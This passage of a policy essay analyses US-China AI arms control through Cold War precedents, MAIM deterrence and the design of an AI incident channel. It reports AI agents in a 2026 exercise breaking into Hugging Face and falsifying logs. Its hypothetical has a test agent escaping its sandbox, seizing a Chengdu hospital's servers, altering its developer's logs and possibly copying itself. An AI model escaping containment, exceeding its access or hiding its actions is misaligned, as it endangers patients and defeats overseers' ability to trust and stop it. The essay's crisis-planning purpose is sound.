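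In 1969 there was still time for a ban, because Soviet tests had not yet produced a true MIRV. Some American officials said it was already too late. In *Why MIRV?*, Krepon quotes a Pentagon official who warned Congress that year that the Soviets might deploy a missile with three warheads without another flight test.

Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority, but they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own, as Stephan Kieninger argues in the Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. Kissinger spent much of 1973 and 1974 seeking Soviet concessions on MIRVs, without success.

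MIRVs favour whoever strikes first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. To destroy all the other side's silos, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles with one warhead each, twice as many as it has, but only 200 missiles with ten warheads each. The US Department of Defense's official history similarly estimates that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could destroy America's best land-based missiles.

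In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about "the implications of a MIRVed world", according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). In 1970 the United States had the lone racer's payoff of 4 and saw little reason to give it up. It wanted a limit once both sides were heading for a payoff of 2, but by then it had deployed hundreds of MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union was about to deploy its own.

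### Is the American lead in AI for sale?

The United States is now ahead in frontier AI, as it once was in MIRVs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the lead is not up for negotiation. After Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that people should take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

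Keeping the American lead in AI out of talks with China makes sense for a rule about human control, since neither country has to give up a weapon or a model to follow the rule. It cannot work for a limit on frontier AI, because such a limit would affect the lead. An American government that will not discuss its lead can still agree with China on how to use AI, but it has little to offer in exchange for a limit on how powerful AI becomes.

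Chinese officials are suspicious of such limits anyway. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that they naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". At the first official talks on AI risk, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to four people who were there. The American proposal on MIRVs in 1970 shows that this suspicion is reasonable, since the country that is ahead may regard a freeze that preserves its lead as fair.

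Some Americans suspect a trap too, fearing that China will exaggerate its weakness to win concessions, as they think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China wants a treaty so that it can cheat. In Dodge and Hochberg's view, American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore the rules. They add that a limit would help China because it is behind, and that inspectors could not count AI as they count missiles. They therefore want the United States to keep as much technology as possible from China and to go as fast as it can.

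The two legal systems do differ, which is a good reason to avoid any agreement that depends on trusting Chinese courts. But Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they say that China will join an agreement only if it expects a comparative advantage. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States because it preferred the deal to the alternative. Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence of smuggled chips shows that export controls can be evaded, so cheating is a problem for their policy as well as for a treaty.

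### Trading chips

The American controls on advanced chips look like promising leverage at first. China raised them in Geneva without prompting, and the US Commerce Department could relax them much faster than an army could dismantle missiles. Washington might, for example, allow more chip sales in return for Chinese limits on the most dangerous models.

If China broke the deal after a year, the Commerce Department could ban chip sales again, but China would keep the chips it had already bought. Rented computing power is easier to take back, because a data centre outside China can cut off a customer the same day. Washington could offer access a few months at a time and renew it as long as China kept to the deal. China would learn less from renting machines than from owning them, and it would be reluctant to depend on a service its rival could switch off. But even a modest offer of this kind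 would be easier to believe than a promise to sell chips for years. In November, however, the United States tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

The controls will also lose value as China's own chips improve. Bessent said that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because they are building their own supply. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies will last another five to ten years, though they acknowledge that Claude largely wrote the section containing this figure. The INF Treaty came eight years after NATO's decision, and if negotiations over chips took as long, the controls could stop mattering before they ended.

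Beijing also has to believe that Washington would keep such a bargain, and American chip policy has already reversed more than once. If Chinese officials expected another reversal after the next election, they would concede little in exchange for looser chip controls and would keep building China's own chip factories. An agreement would be more credible if Congress wrote the terms into law, but Congress is less willing to allow chip sales to China than Trump has been.

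A lead in software is even harder to trade. Soviet inspectors could watch Americans destroy a Pershing missile and know it was gone. If an American company deleted a model, China could not be sure it had kept no copy, and the company's researchers would still know how they trained it. Giving China the model would not work either, because the United States could never get it back and China could remove its safeguards. That leaves only future progress to trade, by pausing or slowing work on the next model. A pause is reversible, but its value depends on whether both sides can check it.

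Political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous period will be before artificial general intelligence arrives, when neither government knows what the other has. Getting through that period faster and more openly could give them a shared view of the risks. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the same collection that racing makes developers cut corners on safety and security. The MIRV case is another reason to doubt that clarity will come in time. By 1974 both governments understood MIRVs much better than in 1970, but the weapons had become harder to give up.

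### Threatening to stop a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different way to turn strength into restraint. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They expect that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival use superintelligence to gain permanent dominance. If all the leading powers could make this threat, none could expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none would have much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

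Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Like the ABM Treaty, MAIM depends on each side remaining vulnerable. A state that made its AI projects impossible to sabotage would appear to be preparing to dominate, much as a state with a perfect missile shield would.

Critics say the proposal lacks a clear red line because AI improves gradually, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, suggests drawing the line at AI that carries out AI research entirely by itself. One critic, David Abecassis, fears that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months to years. They add that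 deterrence can work without a precise line, noting that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response.

Ambiguity is more dangerous here, though, because ordinary work can bring companies closer to the line. Companies in both countries already use AI to do a growing share of their research. A government could cross a vague line without noticing, or its rival could wrongly think it had.

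AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why such mistakes are likely. A rival can see chips and data centres but may not see a better training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed fewer resources than they expected. A state might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless cloud-computing project. If each government assessed the other's programme every three months, the two would make 40 assessments in five years. With a 1% chance each time of mistaking normal work for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in three.

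Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state at all. Such a state would lose its project if it obeyed, and would lose no more if it defied the threat and was sabotaged. If sabotage worked 70% of the time, defiance would still leave a 30% chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would at least force the state to spend heavily on protection, and might push it towards safer methods. Their reply is a good argument that threats could slow a project, but a weaker argument that they would stop it. A rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project to deter a state willing to gamble.

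Escalation becomes the main danger here. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence could slow both sides, but warns that only the threat of missile attack would remain if projects became very hard to sabotage by other means. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. But attribution would matter a great deal afterwards, because China might wrongly blame the United States for an accident or another country's attack and retaliate.

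Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that the race would create much of this danger even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They would reduce it with inspections of data centres, agreed steps of escalation and regular talks about red lines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly finds that a system like MAIM could be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to interfere with it. But inspections and agreed red lines are most of an arms control agreement. If the two governments could negotiate those, they would need the threat mainly to enforce them. Otherwise, each would have to guess how far the other had got and what it would tolerate.

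Other researchers would rather make an attack less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States would have less to fear from a rival that reached AGI first. Resilience is less likely to start a war than preparing sabotage, but a rival could see well-protected data centres as the start of a bid for dominance. It would help to explain the protection to Beijing and limit it to measures an outsider could plausibly call defensive.

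### When building and bargaining work together

Unlike the MIRV programme, NATO's build-up came with an offer that named the Soviet action that would make the missiles unnecessary. The offer also helped NATO to arm. Five European governments had agreed to host the missiles despite enormous protests, and Bohlen and colleagues think they could hold firm partly because the alliance was visibly trying to negotiate. Moscow could no longer count on the protesters to get it a better deal.

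Hegseth's plans for autonomous weapons include no such offer. His new command is not due to open until October 2027 and Congress has refused most of the money for the drones, so the administration could, as with Safeguard, offer to forgo weapons it may never be able to buy. It would have to offer limits on weapons China can see. A limit on large uncrewed ships, whatever software they run, would be easier to check than one on small drones. China would have to accept a limit too, and would do so only if it feared the American ships more than it valued its own.

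An arms buildup makes a deal harder to reach when the state that is arming comes to value its lead more than a limit, as the United States did with MIRVs. It also does so when the rival is already afraid, because more pressure confirms the rival's fears, as in the spiral model. A state can check for the first problem by asking whether it would still accept the deal it says it is arming to get.

Negotiations can also lead to a build-up. In 1972 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made his support for the SALT agreements depend on money for new submarines and bombers, which the agreements did not limit. An AI deal could have the same effect if the Pentagon accepted a rule on nuclear launch in return for faster spending on targeting software. The rule might still be worth having, but the two governments would have to weigh it against the competition they had funded to get it.

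## Which confidence-building measures could work for AI?

Confidence-building measures need no such trade, because they leave both sides' weapons and models alone. Rivals instead share information, set up a fast way to talk, or agree on rules for forces that meet at sea or in the air. These measures can help prevent an accidental war, but they do little to stop a government that wants to fight.

### The Cold War measures

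The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a telegraph link rather than a telephone so that each side had time to read a message carefully before answering, as Freeman and McFarland recount in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). Both governments used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. When Israel attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. But a hotline can also carry lies. When President Jimmy Carter used it in 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government, whose leader Soviet troops had just killed, had asked for help.

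The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required American and Soviet captains to keep clear of each other's ships, and barred them from aiming guns at those ships in mock attacks or shining searchlights at their bridges. The two navies also met every year to go through complaints. Serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1970s, but relations were already improving, so the rules probably account for only part of the drop. The agreement did not stop Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ones off Crimea in 1988. Moscow thought the Americans had no right to be there, a dispute that rules for safe sailing could not settle.

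The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, deal mostly with routine business. Staff on duty day and night exchange short notices in a fixed format, so nobody has to draft or interpret a diplomatic letter. Washington and Moscow exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START alone. Russia stopped sending those in 2023 but said it would still give notice of missile launches under an older agreement, presumably because it did not want a test to be mistaken for an attack.

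Under the Vienna Document, a set of European security rules dating from 1990, states share data on their forces, announce large exercises and accept inspections. In March 2014 about 30 countries used it to send unarmed observers to Ukraine, but armed men kept them out of Crimea. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked it to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near the border. Russia did not answer, invaded less than two weeks later, and stopped sharing data on its forces the following year. Even so, War on the Rocks notes that a state's departure from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning, and Russia's silence did serve as one.

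### Calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a presidential phone link since 1998 and a defence link since 2008, but Beijing has usually not answered in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador, according to Freeman and McFarland. Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer* gives the delay as 24 hours. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged the American radio messages and then ignored them.

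Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, could not reach his Chinese counterpart when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China then suspended the military hotline. It refused another call from Austin in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, saying that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their officers met in Washington in early November 2026 to discuss better arrangements.

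One call over the defence link did work. In autumn 2020 Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a crisis before the election. Unofficial contacts told the Pentagon about their worry, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called to reassure them.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for China's silence on crisis hotlines. Chinese leaders think hotlines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, when Beijing would rather they left. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. And a Chinese officer cannot speak to a foreign government until the top leadership has settled its position, which may take days. Pacific Forum concludes that Washington should stop asking for more hotlines and improve how its own agencies coordinate in a crisis.

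That conclusion is too pessimistic for AI. In 2020 China wanted to know whether an attack was coming, and the caller could tell it. In 2023 it had nothing to gain from hearing Austin explain why the United States had shot down its balloon. China is therefore most likely to use an AI channel when it is frightened and the United States has information to offer, and much less likely to use it when American officials are demanding an explanation.

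### Rules for machines that meet

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, sets out many of the ideas now under discussion. They worried about autonomous systems in places like the South China Sea, where rival forces meet often. A sailor can understand an order to defend his country's claims without starting a war, but an autonomous vessel follows its programming even when its commander would have wanted something else.

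One proposal was an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It attracted little attention at first. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, describes a $100,000 grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) to explore the idea. At the workshop that followed, one participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all previous years.

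The United States and China already have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, which they agreed in 2014 and 2015, and they could extend these to uncrewed craft. The distance kept between craft would matter most. Two vessels heading towards each other, each at 20 knots, close a gap of two kilometres in about a minute and a half. Closing ten kilometres takes them eight minutes, which would give an operator ashore time to notice and take over. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) is devoted to measures of this kind for the Indo-Pacific.

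The rules would also have to cover weapons. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, suggests that both countries promise to require a person's approval for any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* includes his list of measures in a set of essays by American and Chinese experts, which opens with Sisson's. The contributors belong to a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The promise would be easy to keep, because ships shadowing each other in peacetime seldom need to fire within seconds, and it would not affect wartime plans.

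Horowitz and Scharre also proposed marking autonomous systems, for instance with lights or a radio signal. International collision rules already use two red lights, one above the other, for a ship that cannot manoeuvre properly. A similar signal could warn a captain that nobody aboard will answer the radio. Navies would switch the signal off in wartime, and some might avoid it in peacetime too, since a rival could use it to identify vessels to seize without facing a crew. A mark that meant only "no crew" would be more reliable than one describing how autonomous a vessel is, because a software update could make the description false.

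Areas free of autonomous weapons are harder to arrange. The ban would have to cover all armed drones, since outsiders can't tell which ones are autonomous. Leaving out the Taiwan Strait would be the most dangerous omission, but American commanders have talked openly about filling it with drones to stop an invasion. A small zone around a disputed reef, or near the ports where each side keeps its nuclear submarines, would be more realistic.

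Some recent proposals apply the same idea to computer networks. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants both countries to put energy, finance, healthcare and nuclear command systems off limits to autonomous attack, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since two governments could agree to the phrase but interpret it differently. In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua says the human role in many systems is little more than a formal approval, so he thinks governments should have to show that the control is real.

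### Sharing how to test

Kahl proposes that the American and Chinese armed forces exchange their principles and procedures for testing military AI, but not code. He also suggests that they notify each other before exercises with drone swarms and discuss any safety lessons afterwards. A country has reason to help a rival test its weapons because it could be hit if they fail. In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union learn that they were fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks. They wanted the Soviets to do the same, because a Soviet missile launched by a rogue officer would have hit the United States.

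Better tests would also make China's weapons more effective, so the United States has a good reason to share only the methods that mainly prevent accidents. It could share a way to check that a drone returns home when it loses its radio link, but withhold a way to check that the drone recognises camouflaged tanks, which mainly helps it fight. The results of either test should stay secret because they would show an enemy exactly where the drone fails.

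### Designing an incident channel

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. An investor pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that they left open what counts as an incident and who sits at each end.

Reporting has to begin inside each country, because a government can't pass on what a company has not told it. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Al-Sayed notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) that some of the year's hacks came to light only because companies reported themselves. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A crisis channel would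 need reports within roughly one hour of staff first suspecting that an agent has entered a foreign system. The reporting duty should also cover the cloud companies that rent out the machines, since an agent can tamper with its developer's records more easily than with the cloud company's.

The next step is a threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Both can be right if small incidents need only a form:

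| What has happened | What the channel would require |
|---|---|
| An agent enters systems in the other country without permission but does no serious harm | A written notice within a day |
| People's lives or essential services are at risk | A written notice within an hour, then direct contact between technical staff |
| An agent touches nuclear command or early-warning systems | An immediate notice, and word to both leaders |

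The threshold should depend on the harm done, not on proof of who caused it, which may take weeks to establish. It should also be hard to evade. In 2017 Russia declared 12,700 troops for its Zapad exercise, just under the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document would have required it to invite observers.

Officials on duty all night should answer messages, and they need permission in advance to confirm that a message has arrived. Freeman and McFarland favour a text link partly for this reason. A junior Chinese officer who isn't allowed to discuss an incident could still acknowledge a notice without committing Beijing to anything. The notice must then reach the right people. In 1995 Norway told Russia about a research rocket weeks ahead, but the warning never reached the radar crews, and their alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

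The duty officers will also need experts. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about frontier AI but only governments can manage a crisis. Xiao Qian, who works at Tsinghua, would start by designating contact points in the relevant agencies.

A notice should give the time the incident began, the systems affected, the network addresses the activity comes from and a way to stop it. Jiang suggests that the sender also say whether the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The notice does not need to include the model's code, how the company trained it or the purpose of the test. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings, with industry taking part, to agree on definitions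 before incidents happen and review each incident afterwards. They base the proposal on a forum on safety at sea that the two militaries have had since 1998.

Some reports will be false. A third party could imitate an official's voice, so Kahl suggests agreed ways to verify calls and texts, along with a promise by both sides not to fake messages. A government could also lie in a genuine message. Suppose Chinese officials think an American intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If it was an accident, Washington would certainly say so, but if it was an attack, Washington might still call it an accident 80% of the time. The message alone raises the chance that it was an accident only from 50% to 56%. If the Americans also stop the intrusion at a minute they have named, and an attacker would do both only 20% of the time, the chance of an accident rises to 83%.

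The receiver should therefore rely mostly on what its own technicians can check, and the agreement should not oblige it to relax its defenses because of a message. A government that expects to have accidents also has a reason not to lie, because a lie would make its next true message much less useful.

### A hospital in Chengdu

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a task that needs more computing power than the agent has. The agent escapes the test environment, breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu and takes over the servers that hold patients' records. Surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances go to other hospitals.

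The hospital calls the authorities within 20 minutes. Chinese technicians trace the activity to a data centre in Singapore but can't see who is renting the machines. Because patients are in danger, the Chinese duty officer sends a notice at minute 40 with the network addresses and a request to stop the activity. The American officer acknowledges it two minutes later and says nothing yet about the cause.

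The American centre passes the addresses to the cloud company, whose records lead to the developer. The developer's own logs look normal because the agent has altered them. At minute 75 the American officer tells Beijing that the activity is unauthorised and under investigation, and that the cloud company will cut off the machines at minute 80. The Chinese technicians see the activity stop. The hospital still needs hours to recover, but Chinese leaders now have evidence that this was not an American attack. Experts from both countries meet a few weeks later to go over what happened, and the developer has to answer to American regulators.

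The plan would fail if the Chinese officer needed the leadership's approval to send the first notice. It could also fail if the agent had copied itself elsewhere and attacked again at minute 90, so the American message should promise only that the listed machines will go offline. If a Chinese AI agent had disrupted a hospital in Ohio, Washington might get an acknowledgement and then wait a day for anything more. It would have to decide in advance how long it could wait, especially if the two navies were already facing each other near Taiwan.

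### What makes AI harder

A country that sends a launch notice owns the missile it describes, but the country an AI model comes from may have nothing to do with an incident involving that model. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, so an attack that used it could come from a company in Hangzhou, a gang in Manila or a student in Ohio, and Moonshot would have no logs to share. The legal website Lawfare adds that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what its user intended.

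Secrecy could also delay a report. If a government reports that an agent broke out of a well-guarded test, the rival learns that an unreleased model can do this. Officials who want to hide how far ahead their companies are may wait until they're sure the rival has noticed, and by then the victim may have settled on its own explanation. Limiting the notice to effects in the victim's country reduces this problem, though a skilful enough break-in would still reveal what the model can do.

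Definitions will also go out of date quickly. A list of incidents written in 2024 would probably not have included hundreds of AI agents falsifying their logs together. The US and Soviet navies reviewed their 1972 agreement once a year, but an AI channel would need a review every few months, and technical staff should be able to change the forms without waiting for a summit.

### Talk instead of restraint

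War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks a channel between governments would be pointless unless they also regulated AI companies. She fears that talks between states would hide failures by AI developers. Leaders could easily point to a hotline when asked what they had done about AI.

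Dropping the incident channel would not make the two governments any more willing to accept limits. In 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June and on a partial ban on nuclear tests in August, so the first agreement did not prevent the second. The incident channel could even lead to some regulation, because it can't work unless companies have to report incidents. Governments could publish how many notices they exchanged each year and how long the replies took, which would make it hard to present an unused channel as an achievement.

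American critics worry instead that talks encourage concessions to Beijing and bind only the United States. China's poor compliance with a 2015 agreement on hacking lends some support to this worry. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) replies that the United States can also use diplomacy to deliver firm warnings, and that it already has a policy on military AI which it can defend without giving up any capability. This reply is stronger for incident notices than for promises of good behaviour, because if China ignored the channel, the United States would lose little except the information in its own notices.

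That information does have some value, and intelligence officers on both sides would certainly study it. A notice shows how quickly the victim detected the intrusion, and the reply shows how fast the other government can find and stop an agent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that American officials work closely with AI developers to avoid giving away secrets in talks with China, while keeping the companies' interests in mind. The companies could help officials decide in advance which details a notice must contain, but they would probably want it to contain very little, even when a hospital needed to know more.

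## What have governments agreed so far?

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed an emergency channel for AI in November 2023, about three years before the agreement to create one. They met at Woodside, near San Francisco, two weeks after both governments had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the two leaders told their officials to begin talks the next year.

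### Geneva and Lima

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. Diplomats and White House staff ran the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's list of participants, which appears in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), includes no defence ministry from either side. It does include the US Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls that Chinese delegates wanted to discuss. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that China had taken a firm stance against American "restrictions and suppression". The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under the Biden administration.

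Americans who worked on the talks disagree about why they failed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks the Chinese found the risk of losing control of AI too abstract, because they were mainly interested in spreading AI through their economy. If so, an alarming enough AI model could change minds in Beijing. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese knew or cared so little, since their technologists follow American AI closely. If he is right, the delegation may have been holding out for better terms on chips, and alarm alone would not change China's position.

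Biden and Xi reached one agreement before Biden left office. In Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, and the Chinese government's summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also said that both countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase vague enough for any army to accept.

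The sentence on nuclear weapons that Xi accepted in Lima in November 2024 covers only the decision to use them. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. Their wording would cover the software that tells a president whether missiles are coming. An international summit in Seoul used it again in September 2024, but China declined to endorse the summit's document. Under the Lima wording, either country could let a program classify a radar signal or draft the president's options, although the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

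Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He says they did not seem particularly interested.

### After Mythos

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start formal talks on governing AI. A Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that they would launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The month before, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from the public. Officials in both countries were alarmed. Even so, on the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing, just days before the agreement, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported such talks.

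This is some evidence for Sullivan's explanation of Geneva, because China agreed to talk even though Washington had not lifted its chip controls. But the subject had also become easier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, a goal both governments can share without giving up anything of their own.

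In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent doubted that the two countries would be holding discussions if China were ahead in AI. He said the United States would write its own best practices and values into the arrangements and then "roll those out to the world". This would not have reassured officials in Beijing who already suspected a trap. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the summit had helped put AI on a more pragmatic footing. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina project, described the new channels as an "uncertain promise".

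Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggested discussing chips in separate meetings so that they did not spoil the atmosphere. But in September the governments held what the Chinese commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Discussing chips, tariffs and AI safety together makes it easier to trade concessions on one for concessions on another. It also means that tariff disputes could disrupt the safety talks, and the current trade truce runs only until about 10 January 2027.

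### Two accounts of September

Xi came to Washington a few days later. Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. After the summit, each government published its own account.

The American and Chinese texts match almost word for word on AI. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House said that the countries had established the dialogue and that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which the countries agreed to establish the dialogue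 and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Only the White House wording would have allowed a meeting before November.

The larger difference is that the American text is about "super intelligence" and the Chinese one is about AI. This hardly matters while Trump uses the two terms interchangeably. But a later administration that used "superintelligence" as researchers do could argue that the United States had agreed to report only incidents involving systems that nobody has yet reported building.

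Neither text defines an incident. At the trade talks, the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That would be a high bar, and the US government might not think an AI agent that shut down one Chinese hospital had met it.

The Chinese text also included a promise that the armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It did not specify whether the memorandum would cover AI.

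The two governments disagree about what the dialogue should lead to. Guo called it an important pathway to governing AI worldwide and wanted the United Nations at the centre, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China had said the same about the UN in Geneva two years earlier. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Trump also ruled out much openness between the two countries, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. The dialogue can survive this disagreement while it is only an exchange of views, but the disagreement would become a problem as soon as anyone proposed inspections.

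### What happened in November

The two militaries met first, when their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group gathered in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News reports that the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. It also calls this the group's first meeting, but a Chinese defence spokesperson called it the fourth, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. According to a Pentagon press release republished by Defense-Aerospace, American and Chinese officers held the first by video in October 2020. Four meetings in six years is not many for a group meant to prevent crises. The Chinese spokesperson spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, and did not mention AI.

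The memorandum was still unfinished in late November. Disagreements among American officials had slowed work on it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The United States was therefore at least partly responsible for the delay, although Beijing has usually been the side that does not answer calls. Naval officers from both countries also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how their ships and aircraft had followed the existing rules for encounters. The meeting was routine, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* does not mention uncrewed vessels.

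On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public description of the AI dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said they were establishing the incident channel, so it was not yet working more than six weeks after the summit.

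It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session, because neither government seems to have reported a separate meeting of officials. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described that meeting as a way to advance the dialogue, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. If the leaders' meeting was the session, it met the deadline, but the two presidents also had tariffs, Taiwan and fentanyl to discuss, so they cannot have spent long on how to test a model. Otherwise, the two governments apparently missed the only date they had set. They have not published a definition of an incident, a list of topics or the names of the offices that would respond to messages on the channel.

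### "Involved" in what?

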